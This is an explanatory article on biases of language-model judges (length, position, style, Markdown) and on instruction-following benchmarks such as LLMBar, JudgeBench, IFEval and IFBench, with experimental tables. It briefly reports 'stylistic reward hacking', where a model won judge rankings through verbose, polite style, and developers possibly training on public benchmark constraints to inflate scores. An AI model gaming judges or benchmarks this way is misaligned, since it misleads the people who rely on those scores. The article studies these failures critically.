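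Conversely, if shorter answers are better more often, a judge that favors length can also show a correlation near zero. It would therefore help to know the correlation between length and the human votes on the same pairs, which a judge that always agreed with people would match. With 2,391 pairs, sampling alone typically shifts a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, so none of the 21 values differs detectably from zero, and their order is not meaningful.

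*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that look at images, uses a measure that avoids the first of these problems. The measure is a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is better. The perfect judge in the invented example scores 100% on both, for a difference of zero. The biased judge gets 50 of 60 right (83%) when the longer answer is better and all 40 right when the shorter one is, for a difference of −17 points, where the negative sign means that it favours short answers.

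Soumik's test is small, and an answer 2.8 times as long may include explanations that some readers would value, in which case a tie isn't clearly the right verdict. But the judges weren't choosing by length alone. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other had been cut short. All the judges, including the two that did not favor expanded answers, preferred the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time.

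### Padding the better answer

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports the most informative test so far. The paper mainly studies typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. For comparison, it tests two ordinary model judges from 2024 and five from 2026.

They used 500 mathematics and science questions from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judges' biases. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two answers to each question, both correct, but one clearer and more coherent. One question is to find the price of a pen that costs $1 less than a magazine, which costs half as much as a $4 book. The better answer works through the subtraction in plain sentences, while the worse one does so in slang, with a "boom" when it reaches the price of the magazine.

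GPT-4 Turbo then padded an answer with sentences that were "relevant to the topic but semantically redundant". In the example, the padded version of the better answer includes remarks such as "interestingly enough" and a statement that the reader can firmly conclude what the pen costs, but no new information.

CALM padded only the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better one in a separate test, because padding the worse answer exposes only judges that reward padding. A judge that penalizes padding makes mistakes when the better answer is padded, so it looks reliable in a test that pads only the worse one. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer.

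| Judge | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the familiar bias toward longer answers. Its accuracy fell by 14 points when the worse answer was padded and rose by nine when the better answer was padded. GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five judges from 2026 penalised padding. Their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded and hardly changed when the worse answer was.

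Some verdicts change simply because a judge isn't perfectly consistent, so Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. If RR is the share of verdicts that stay the same after padding and CR the share that stay the same after repetition, the excess is

$$E = (1 - \text{RR}) - (1 - \text{CR}) = \text{CR} - \text{RR}$$

When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, GPT-6.1 Sol changed about 20 verdicts in 100, compared with about one in 100 when they repeated the prompt unchanged. The difference, or excess, was 19 per 100, and it was between 10 and 17 for the other four 2026 judges. Lukassen and colleagues call an excess a bias only if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5, and all five judges met that condition. When they padded the worse answer instead, no judge met it, and no excess was higher than 3.

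Whether to call this a bias is debatable. The instructions told the judges not to let length influence them, and it evidently did. But CALM's instructions for writing the better answer asked for clarity, including concise language, so padding damages one of the qualities that made that answer better. The padded answer about the pen may still be easier to follow than the slang, but a person could reasonably disagree. Lukassen and colleagues had no human verdicts on the padded pairs, so nobody knows how many of the changed verdicts were mistakes.

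Reward models, which score answers during training, show a similar pattern. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, measuring how often each preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. The four built on large language models were less accurate when the correct answer was the wordy one. The accuracy of one, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. The accuracy of the fifth, built on an older and much smaller kind of language model called DeBERTa, rose from 49.5% to 83.7%. Like GPT-3.5 Turbo, it seems to have rewarded length.

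Soumik's results fit less well, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B favored expanded answers in 2026 tests. Both models are older than the five that Lukassen and colleagues call judges of 2026, so the preference may have reversed between generations. The prompts may also explain the difference, since Soumik's basic prompt asked only for a verdict and reasons, while Lukassen and colleagues told the judge to ignore length. Or redundant sentences may be less attractive than whatever the expanded answers contained. Running the same judges on both sets of pairs would help to choose between these explanations, but nobody seems to have done so.

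The qualities a judge is asked to assess may also affect whether it rewards length. Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer, then had eight typed decision models judge six qualities separately. On average, padding raised the worse answer's chance of winning by about three percentage points on level of detail and two on depth, and lowered it by about two each on relevance and accuracy. These effects are small, but they suggest that a judge might be slightly more likely to choose a padded answer when its prompt lists both depth and level of detail, as MT-Bench's does, than when the prompt asks only about relevance.

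The experiments suggest that the newest judges don't have the bias towards longer answers that Dubois and colleagues corrected for in 2024. They penalise words that add nothing, while several slightly older models still reward length. The low correlations in the 21-judge audit are compatible with either tendency. The old bias still matters where an old judge is used without the correction, as in EvalScope's version of AlpacaEval, which probably still favours wordy models.

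The regression would also work with a judge that penalizes length, since $\phi$ can be negative. Removing the length term would then raise the scores of wordy models. This would be right if the judge had unfairly rejected good long answers, but it would cancel a deserved penalty if the judge had rejected them for being tedious to read.

### Position bias

The two well-known biases in the early work on model judges are length and position, and the newer results agree better on position. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37 more verdicts per 100 than when the same comparison was simply repeated, and GPT-4o changed 21 more. The five 2026 judges changed between one and six more. Soumik likewise found almost no position bias in any of the five judges.

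Two of the 21 judges in the audit by Norman and colleagues still had a clear position bias. The worse of them, Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B, picked the answer in the same position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. It was also the most consistent judge when the team repeated identical prompts, so a developer who checked only repeatability would have rated it very highly. All eight typed decision models were also biased by position, with an excess of 8 to 24 verdicts in 100. Judging every pair in both orders is therefore still worthwhile with small or specialised judges, but probably makes little difference with the leading ones.

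## Whether model judges prefer an attractive answer to a compliant one

Length, headings, fluent prose and a friendly tone can all make a poor answer look good. When a judge picks the wrong answer, formatting or tone may have influenced the choice, or the judge may have failed to detect a factual error or a violated instruction. These failures are easy to confuse because any of them can produce the same verdict.

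*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a judge should first check whether each answer follows the instruction, then whether it is correct, and use style to decide only when the answers are level on both. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the false answer "Barcelona" should beat the true statement "1+1=2" because it at least attempts the question. This order makes sense for the request but less so for constraints. Under a 50-word limit, a judge that applied it strictly would prefer a false 50-word explanation of why the sky is blue to a true one of 51 words.

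### A plain answer against a polished one

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar, a test of judges with 419 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. For 100 "natural" pairs, the team started from existing collections of human preferences and edited or discarded any pair where the choice was a matter of taste. One discarded pair had "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" as answers to an instruction to write a yes-or-no question. People had marked the first as better, but both follow the instruction.

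The team designed the other 319 pairs, called "adversarial", to mislead judges. In most of them, the attractive answer is a good answer to a different instruction. For example, one instruction is to calculate the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The compliant answer is just "96". The other answer explains in full sentences how to find the surface area of any cube and gives the formula $6s^2$, but never calculates anything.

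For 134 of these pairs, a program searched a dataset for an instruction similar to the original. The team then paired a weak model's answer to the original with the dataset's answer to the similar instruction. A person or a stronger model had written the dataset's answer. For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction. For example, it changed a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" to one about "bigger fish to fry", so the competing answer explains the wrong phrase well. GPT-4 also wrote deliberately unhelpful answers for 47 pairs, and the team wrote the last 46 pairs by hand.

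The team then kept only difficult pairs. Four judges based on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, compared each pair in both orders. The team dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. Finally, they checked the remaining pairs themselves.

Team members who had not built the pairs judged a sample of 80, with two people judging each pair. They agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs (95%) and 18 of 20 natural ones (90%). The table shows how often five models picked the compliant answer. The plain prompt asks only which answer is better, and the last column uses the team's improved prompt.

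| Judge | Natural pairs, plain prompt | Adversarial pairs, plain prompt | Adversarial pairs, improved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 82.8% |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 60.7% | 69.5% |
| Falcon 180B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 51.3% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 77.0% | 32.6% | 43.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.0% | 32.0% | 38.9% |

On the adversarial pairs, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-3.5's low score is partly a result of how the pairs were selected, because the team had removed those it judged correctly. LLaMA-2 wasn't used in that selection but did almost as badly. On the 134 pairs with a similar instruction from the same dataset, it picked the compliant answer only 19% of the time. Its verdict was the same in both orders for 87% of the pairs, so it was consistently choosing the polished answer to the wrong question rather than guessing.

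Falcon scores close to 50% for a different reason. Its verdict changed on about 60% of the adversarial pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50% when results are averaged over both orders.

Reward models had the same weakness. One trained on human preferences scored 38.0% on the adversarial pairs, and a similar one trained on model preferences scored 31.1%. A language model trained with either reward model might therefore learn to polish its answers at the expense of following instructions.

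These results don't show how often judges make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the team chose difficult pairs. On the natural pairs, even GPT-3.5 was right 79% of the time.

### When the instruction itself is unusual

Zeng and colleagues also tested judges on the kind of constraint that IFEval checks by program. Each pair had a plain answer from a weak model and a better-written one. A program searched for a constraint that only the plain answer happened to meet, such as "exactly 23 words" or "not containing the word 'them'". They added this constraint to the instruction and said that meeting it mattered more than the quality of the answer.

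On these 89 pairs, GPT-4 picked the compliant answer between 40% and 56% of the time, depending on the prompt. GPT-3.5 picked it between 19% and 29% of the time. A verifier would get every pair right, because a program had already established which answer met the constraint. This is strong evidence for using programs to check countable constraints, at least with judges from 2023.

In another test, the instruction asked for an unhelpful answer. GPT-4 correctly chose the unhelpful answer about 97% of the time, but GPT-3.5 did so only 20% of the time and LLaMA-2 6%. When the instruction asked for a helpful answer instead, all three judged the same pairs almost perfectly. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 could evidently tell which answer was helpful, but they chose it even when the user had asked for the other one. (GPT-3.5 again had the disadvantage that the team had selected the pairs to be hard for it.)

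### How later judges do on LLMBar

Model judges improved quickly. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested 38 models with a short prompt from the LLMBar study. On the adversarial pairs, GPT-4o scored 84.5%, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 83.1%, and OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 88.6%. A January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 scored only 36.4%.

Soumik (April 2026) tested five judges on 200 LLMBar pairs between April and June 2025. With a basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 83.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 80.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 74.0%, GPT-4o 73.4% and Llama 3.3 70B 66.5%. GPT-4o's score is 11 points lower than in Liu and colleagues' test, but the two scores aren't comparable because Soumik let the judges declare a tie and counted every tie as wrong. Soumik also describes all 419 LLMBar pairs as adversarial, although 100 are not, so it is unclear how many adversarial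 pairs the sample contained.

None of these tests includes a judge released in 2026. The newest models may well do better, since the best of them were about as accurate as people at checking single requirements in research reports. But in that test the judge was given the requirement to check, whereas in LLMBar it has to detect, without being told what to look for, that a good-looking answer addresses a different question.

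The judge's prompt also matters. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same pairs with the prompts from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, three benchmarks that use a model judge. They also tested GPT-4o on 200 pairs from MT-Bench, where the right answer is the one that people preferred.

| Prompt given to GPT-4o | Adversarial LLMBar pairs | MT-Bench pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt from the LLMBar study | 84.5% | 79.8% |
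| Arena-Hard | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| WildBench | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| AlpacaEval | 70.2% | 83.7% |

Judging with the three benchmark prompts matched people's preferences slightly better than judging with the short prompt, but detected non-compliance less often. AlpacaEval's prompt and the short one differed by about 46 pairs on LLMBar but only about eight on MT-Bench, and the smaller difference could be chance. Averaged over 25 open models, Arena-Hard's prompt showed the same pattern, while AlpacaEval's did worse than the short prompt on both sets.

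Tuning a judge's prompt to agree with human votes might make the judge worse at checking instructions when voters overlook an instruction or don't much care about it. This makes AlpacaEval's win rate a doubtful measure of instruction-following in the narrow sense, even when the judge is a strong model.

### When the judge misses an error

Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench to test whether judges can recognise a correct answer when they cannot rely on style. They took difficult questions whose answers a program can check and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. For each question that received both right and wrong answers, they paired a right one with a wrong one. The two answers are similar in style because the same model wrote both.

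The finished set has 350 pairs: 154 on university-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Each judge read every pair in both orders, using Arena-Hard's prompt. If a judge chose a different answer in each order, the team counted its verdict as wrong.

| Judge | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
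| o1-preview | 75.4% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning effort) | 80.9% |

Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing, which they put at 50%. A judge that guessed afresh each time would score about 25%, because it would have to be right in both orders. Guessing scores 50% only if the judge picks the same answer when the order changes. GPT-4o had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it still failed on more than four pairs in ten.

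The three highest scores belong to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort and 80.9% at high, where it judged every programming pair correctly. This suggests that a judge often has to solve the problem itself before it can tell which solution is correct.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues asked four models to answer the questions directly and compared the results with the models' accuracy as judges. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 64.6% and 64.3%. Overall, seeing a correct answer next to a wrong one helped the models surprisingly little, though they were better at judging than solving in mathematics and worse in programming.

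The set is also especially hard for GPT-4o, because it contains only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got wrong. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the pairs instead, its accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. This is a problem for developers who use a model to judge its own answers or those of a stronger model, because the judge is least reliable on the questions that the model under test is most likely to get wrong.

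A preference for attractive answers doesn't explain these failures. Telling GPT-4o to ignore style wouldn't help it find a mistake in a proof it can't follow.

### Style against correctness

In ordinary comparisons, answers differ in both style and correctness. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to measure how much weight judges give to each. They changed Arena-Hard's prompt so that the judge stated its preference overall and on five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. This gave each language model they tested, most of them versions of Llama 3 8B, an overall score and a score for each criterion.

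The team measured how closely each separate score followed the overall score across the models. The table gives the average Pearson correlation for four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give the criteria very different weights, with the most weight on style. They use this to explain why one small Llama model ranked above GPT-4. Its answers were "verbose, didactic, blandly polite", a result they call stylistic reward hacking.

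Style scores and overall scores are nearly interchangeable, but this correlation doesn't show how much weight the judge gave to style, or that style caused its preference. The same judge supplied all six verdicts, so it might have chosen a winner for other reasons and then credited the winner with better style. More accurate models may also write better, so style scores could follow overall scores even if the judge considered only accuracy. The correlation for correctness is also high.

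Their other experiment is better evidence because it changes one thing at a time. The team altered all of the highest-scoring model's answers in one way and measured how much of its original score the model lost.

| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

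If the model's original score had been 50, adding one important factual error to every answer would have lowered it to 43.5, while making the answers sarcastic would have lowered it to 2. The team added the factual errors by hand, for instance by writing that a condition never holds when it always does. GPT-4o-mini made the other changes and was told not to alter any claims.

Penalising sarcasm is defensible, since an obnoxious tone affects every sentence, while the factual change affects only one, and many people would reject an answer that insulted them. The small penalty for a false statement is more worrying, but it may have more to do with the judge's ability than with a preference for style. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, chosen because it was cheap, and it got only half of the JudgeBench pairs right. It may have missed many of the false statements, and a stronger judge might well have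 penalised them more.

The large penalty for compression fits the length bias of judges at the time. Researchers also found in 2024 that a constant answer, unrelated to the prompt, could get top scores from model judges.

### Markdown against plain prose

Soumik tested the effect of formatting alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two versions of an answer to each of 50 questions, with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. Five judges compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose.

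To check whether readers share the judges' preferences, two people then chose between the versions on 30 of the pairs.

| Who chose | Bias score, all 50 pairs | Chose Markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
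| Two people | not tested | 57% | 43% |

Four of the five judges chose Markdown much more often than the people did. For the two Gemini models and Claude, the preference for Markdown was stronger than any preference about length, while Llama's preferences for Markdown and for longer answers were about equally strong. Llama apparently called about a quarter of the pairs ties, which is the only reason it looks the most moderate of the four. When it chose a winner, it chose Markdown 96% of the time. GPT-4o, the fifth judge, chose Markdown 57% of the time, the same as the people.

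The human sample is very small. It consists of Soumik, who knew what the experiment was about, and one volunteer. (A second volunteer picked the first answer on all 30 pairs, so Soumik left those verdicts out.) The two people chose Markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. Soumik gives the combined figure of 57% a margin of error of about 13 points. Even at the upper end, 70%, people would choose Markdown much less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

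The 30 pairs may also exaggerate some of the gaps. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias score is +0.94 on those pairs and +0.76 on the full set. The people also saw proper headings and bold type, whereas a language model receives the hash signs and asterisks as text. This probably made Markdown more appealing to the people, so it doesn't explain why the judges favored it more.

### When formatting is part of quality

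One defence of the judges is that readers also like clear formatting. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to cook from, and a table makes prices easier to compare. If a user would choose the formatted answer for that reason, the judge's preference for it reflects a real benefit to the user. Formatting also influences human voters on Chatbot Arena, which is why the site offers a ranking with style control.

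Soumik's results by subject give this defence some support. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time. On creative writing, Gemini's bias score fell to +0.25 and Claude's to zero, while GPT-4o preferred prose, with a score of −0.45. The judges favoured structure most where it is likely to help, so they weren't simply rewarding Markdown wherever it appeared. However, each of these scores comes from only 20 verdicts. Soumik also doesn't report the human choices by subject, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would also want Markdown on every mathematics question.

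Formatting counts towards quality when it helps the reader use the content and the reader's screen can display it. Bullet points would spoil a message of condolence, and Markdown symbols are a nuisance in a plain text file. The prompt can also determine the right format. If the user asks for a single paragraph, a list breaks the instruction even if it is easy to read, and a judge that prefers the list makes the same mistake LLaMA-2 made with the cube.

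The defence also can't justify turning a slight preference into a nearly unanimous one. Suppose 57% of readers would choose the Markdown version of every pair. A judge that always picks Markdown agrees with a randomly chosen reader 57% of the time. A judge that picks Markdown at random 57% of the time agrees only about 51% of the time ($0.57^2 + 0.43^2$). Always picking Markdown therefore predicts a single vote better.

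On a leaderboard, though, the same judge would give a model that uses Markdown a 100% win rate against an equally good model that writes prose, while readers would give it 57%. A judge can test well for agreement with people and still badly exaggerate the difference between two models. AlpacaEval uses the judge's probabilities, but this would avoid the exaggeration only if the judge assigned Markdown a probability near 57%.

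### Which remedies worked

Soumik compared nine ways of using a judge. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced its preference for Markdown most consistently, but not by much. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias score fell from +0.76 to +0.60 and Claude's from +0.68 to +0.49. Judging in both orders made almost no difference, as one would expect, since the Markdown version is equally attractive in either position. Combining step-by-step reasoning, scoring on five criteria and judging in both orders lowered Llama's bias slightly but raised Claude's to +0.73.

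Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging them, or telling the judge to disregard formatting. Neither was among the nine methods tested. Removing the formatting would remove any benefit it gives the reader, and would make a compliant answer look non-compliant if the user had asked for bullet points. Telling the judge to disregard formatting may not be enough, since the judges from 2026 still penalised padding when their prompt told them to ignore length.

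The methods had larger effects on overall accuracy. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, Soumik measured how often each judge matched the human verdict, including ties. The table compares these results with those on LLMBar, where one answer is always better.

| Judge | MT-Bench: basic → combined | LLMBar: basic → reasoning | LLMBar: basic → both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 87.0% | 74.0% → 70.0% |
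| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 83.0% | 80.0% → 78.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 70.5% | 66.5% → 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 83.5% | 83.5% → 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 76.4% | 73.4% → 62.3% |

The combined method clearly helped Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash on MT-Bench and probably helped Llama. It made Flash the most accurate judge in the study, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude cost about 15 times as much with the same method.

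Judging in both orders lowers every judge's score on LLMBar, mostly because of the scoring. When a judge's two verdicts conflict, the method records a tie, which is always wrong on a test where one answer is better. Fewer ties may also explain part of Claude's 13-point gain from reasoning. On MT-Bench, step-by-step reasoning cut the number of ties Claude declared from 98 to 14. If the same happened on LLMBar, part of the gain came from Claude choosing an answer more often rather than being fooled less often.

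In 2023, Zeng and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning could make a model judge less accurate. They gave GPT-4 a few rules, the main one being to put compliance with the instruction ahead of helpfulness and level of detail. The rules raised its accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%. Adding step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 76.6%, because the written reasoning often favored the better-looking answer.

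Their improved prompt kept the rules and added two steps. GPT-4 wrote its own answer for comparison, and up to three questions that a good answer should satisfy. For "Give three tips for staying healthy", its first question was whether the output contained exactly three tips. These questions work like a small rubric, although the judge still gives one overall verdict. The rules and the two steps together raised accuracy to 82.8%, only two points more than the rules alone, so most of the improvement came from telling the judge that following the instruction mattered most.

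## Whether constraint scores carry over to constraints a model has not trained on

IFEval has only 25 types of constraint, and its verifiers are public. A developer can generate thousands of new prompts from the same 25 types and train a model on them. This will raise the model's IFEval score whether or not the model gets better at following other instructions.

Some developers train models on IFEval's own constraints. The technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, cited in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), describes making training data by combining requests with these constraints. Teaching a model to respect a word limit is reasonable, but a user may well want something that isn't among IFEval's 25 constraint types, and the IFEval score might then be a poor guide to what the model will do.

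### A test with new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test how well models handle unfamiliar constraints. It has 58 constraint types that are not in IFEval. They collected some from people who use language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only constraints that a short Python program can check.

| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
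| Format | 14 | End every sentence with an emoji |
| Words | 13 | Use only words whose length is a prime number |
| Custom | 11 | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order |
| Count | 9 | Mention at least a given number of people's names |
| Ratio | 5 | Write two statements for every question |
| Sentence | 3 | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last |
| Copy | 3 | Repeat the request with its first word changed, and don't answer it |

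The custom constraints come with their own requests. For the other categories, the team added one or two constraints to a request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used requests that the public version of WildChat leaves out, so that models were unlikely to have trained on them. People then checked that the constraint in every prompt suited the request, since a constraint about code, for example, makes no sense on a request for a summary. The set has 300 prompts, with strict and loose scores as in IFEval.

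IFBench also has two settings. In the single-turn setting, the request and the constraints arrive together. In the multi-turn setting, the conversation already contains a request and an answer, and the user asks for the answer to be rewritten to meet a constraint. Rewriting seems to be easier. After training on single-turn prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 45.9% in the single-turn setting and 71.7% in the multi-turn one. Scores below are single-turn unless otherwise noted.

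### The gap in 2025 and in 2026

When IFBench came out, some models with only two billion parameters already scored above 80% on IFEval, but much larger models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also developed IFBench, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In May 2026, Ai2 published these results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models:

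| Model | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page is now 83.3%, for another setting of Grok 4.3. Artificial Analysis runs each of 294 prompts five times, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025, but a change in method could hardly explain such a large rise.

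The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores has narrowed but not closed. The tracking site LLM Stats lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0% on IFEval and 76.5% on IFBench, a gap of 18.5 points, compared with 53.5 for Tülu 3 8B. This comparison is rough because the two Qwen scores may come from different settings, and the two models differ in size and generation.

Ai2 and Artificial Analysis disagree about whether IFBench is saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to tell models apart. Ai2 wrote in its May article that it was not, but five weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its overall index "due to saturation", because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. With 294 prompts, a score of 76% has a margin of error of about five points either way. Repeating the prompts reduces the randomness in the answers, but not the error that comes from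 which prompts are in the set. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are only 1.2 points apart, so IFBench can't rank them, but it could still separate both from the Claude models, which were at least 17 points behind.

In Ai2's article, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis offers an explanation for these differences between companies. He argues that developers put most of their effort into coding and tool use, and that progress there rarely improves instruction-following. If he is right, the companies with high scores have probably worked on this skill specifically. They might also have trained their models on IFBench itself, whose 58 constraints and verifiers have been public since 2025. There is no evidence that any did, but the objection to high IFEval scores now applies to high IFBench scores too.

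### Practice or difficulty

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints, meaning that the models have learned those constraints too narrowly. The gap between the two scores doesn't establish this, because the new constraints are also harder, and the team deliberately looked for challenging ones. A model trained on neither set would presumably satisfy "at least 400 words" more often than "at least 10 palindromes, each at least 5 characters long".

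Most people would fail some of the new constraints, such as alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables. Language models have the added difficulty that they process text as tokens, which are often whole words and don't directly show letters or syllables. A model can fail these prompts because it can't count syllables, even if it interprets the instruction correctly.

Training a model on the 58 constraints themselves would directly separate the two explanations. If it then scored 95%, lack of practice would explain most of the gap, whereas if it stayed at 50%, the constraints would be too hard for it. Pyatkin and colleagues don't report this experiment, perhaps because it would defeat the purpose of an unseen test. They did train models on related constraints, which provides partial evidence.

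### Training on some constraints and testing on others

For training, the team wrote 29 more constraints, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They attached up to six constraints to each request, leaving out contradictory combinations. They trained models on these prompts with RLVR, using 16 answers to each prompt. The table shows the effect of this training on Tülu 3 8B, starting from the version that had completed its DPO stage.

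| Constraints | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **IFEval, overall** | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| Letter case | 82.9% | 92.0% |
| Format | 94.2% | 99.2% |
| Keywords | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| Length | 68.6% | 89.3% |
| **IFBench, overall** | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Count | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| Format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| Sentence | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| Words | 7.0% | 48.1% |

Training on constraints evidently helped the model follow constraints outside the training set, especially those on individual words, but it also lowered the model's AlpacaEval score. The model still failed more than half of IFBench while passing over 90% of IFEval, which suggests that much of the gap arises because IFBench's constraints are harder, at least for a model of this size.

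The rise from 7.0% to 48.1% on word constraints combines transfer to new constraints with practice on very similar ones, and the published scores don't separate the two. The training list, IFTrain, and the test list, IFBench, both contain a constraint that puts a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence, in almost identical words. IFTrain also requires a palindrome where IFBench requires ten, and bans repeating any word where IFBench limits the number of repeats. Another IFTrain rule is that the answer must start and end with the same word, and IFBench applies the same rule to each paragraph. These overlaps affect four of the 13 word constraints in IFBench.

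The team tested how much it helps to train on a benchmark's own constraints by combining all 29 IFTrain constraints with 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. Training on all 25 gave the best IFEval score, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many the team added. A developer can therefore raise a model's IFEval score by training it on IFEval's own templates without improving it much on other constraints.

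Another experiment kept the templates and changed the numbers in them. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on such separate ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's did about as well as those trained on the test's range alone, and often better. This is fairly good evidence of narrow learning because only the number differs, though stopping after three sentences may take somewhat different skills from stopping after thirty.

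The team also left IFEval's categories out of training one at a time. Leaving out length or keywords hurt the IFEval score most. Leaving out letter case or format barely affected it, and the model still scored about 90%. The model already met 94.2% of format constraints before this training, so it had little left to learn about them, while length and keywords had the most room for improvement. The experiment therefore mainly shows which categories the model still needed to practice, and is weak evidence that skill with format carries over from other constraints.

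The strongest evidence against relying on IFEval comes from a comparison of two training methods. The team trained the same version of Tülu on the same prompts, once with further DPO and once with RLVR. Each DPO pair had one answer that met every constraint and one that didn't.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 81.1% | 25.5% |
| More DPO | 79.7% | 29.3% |
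| RLVR, same prompts as DPO | 89.7% | 30.6% |
| RLVR, final recipe | 92.2% | 44.6% |

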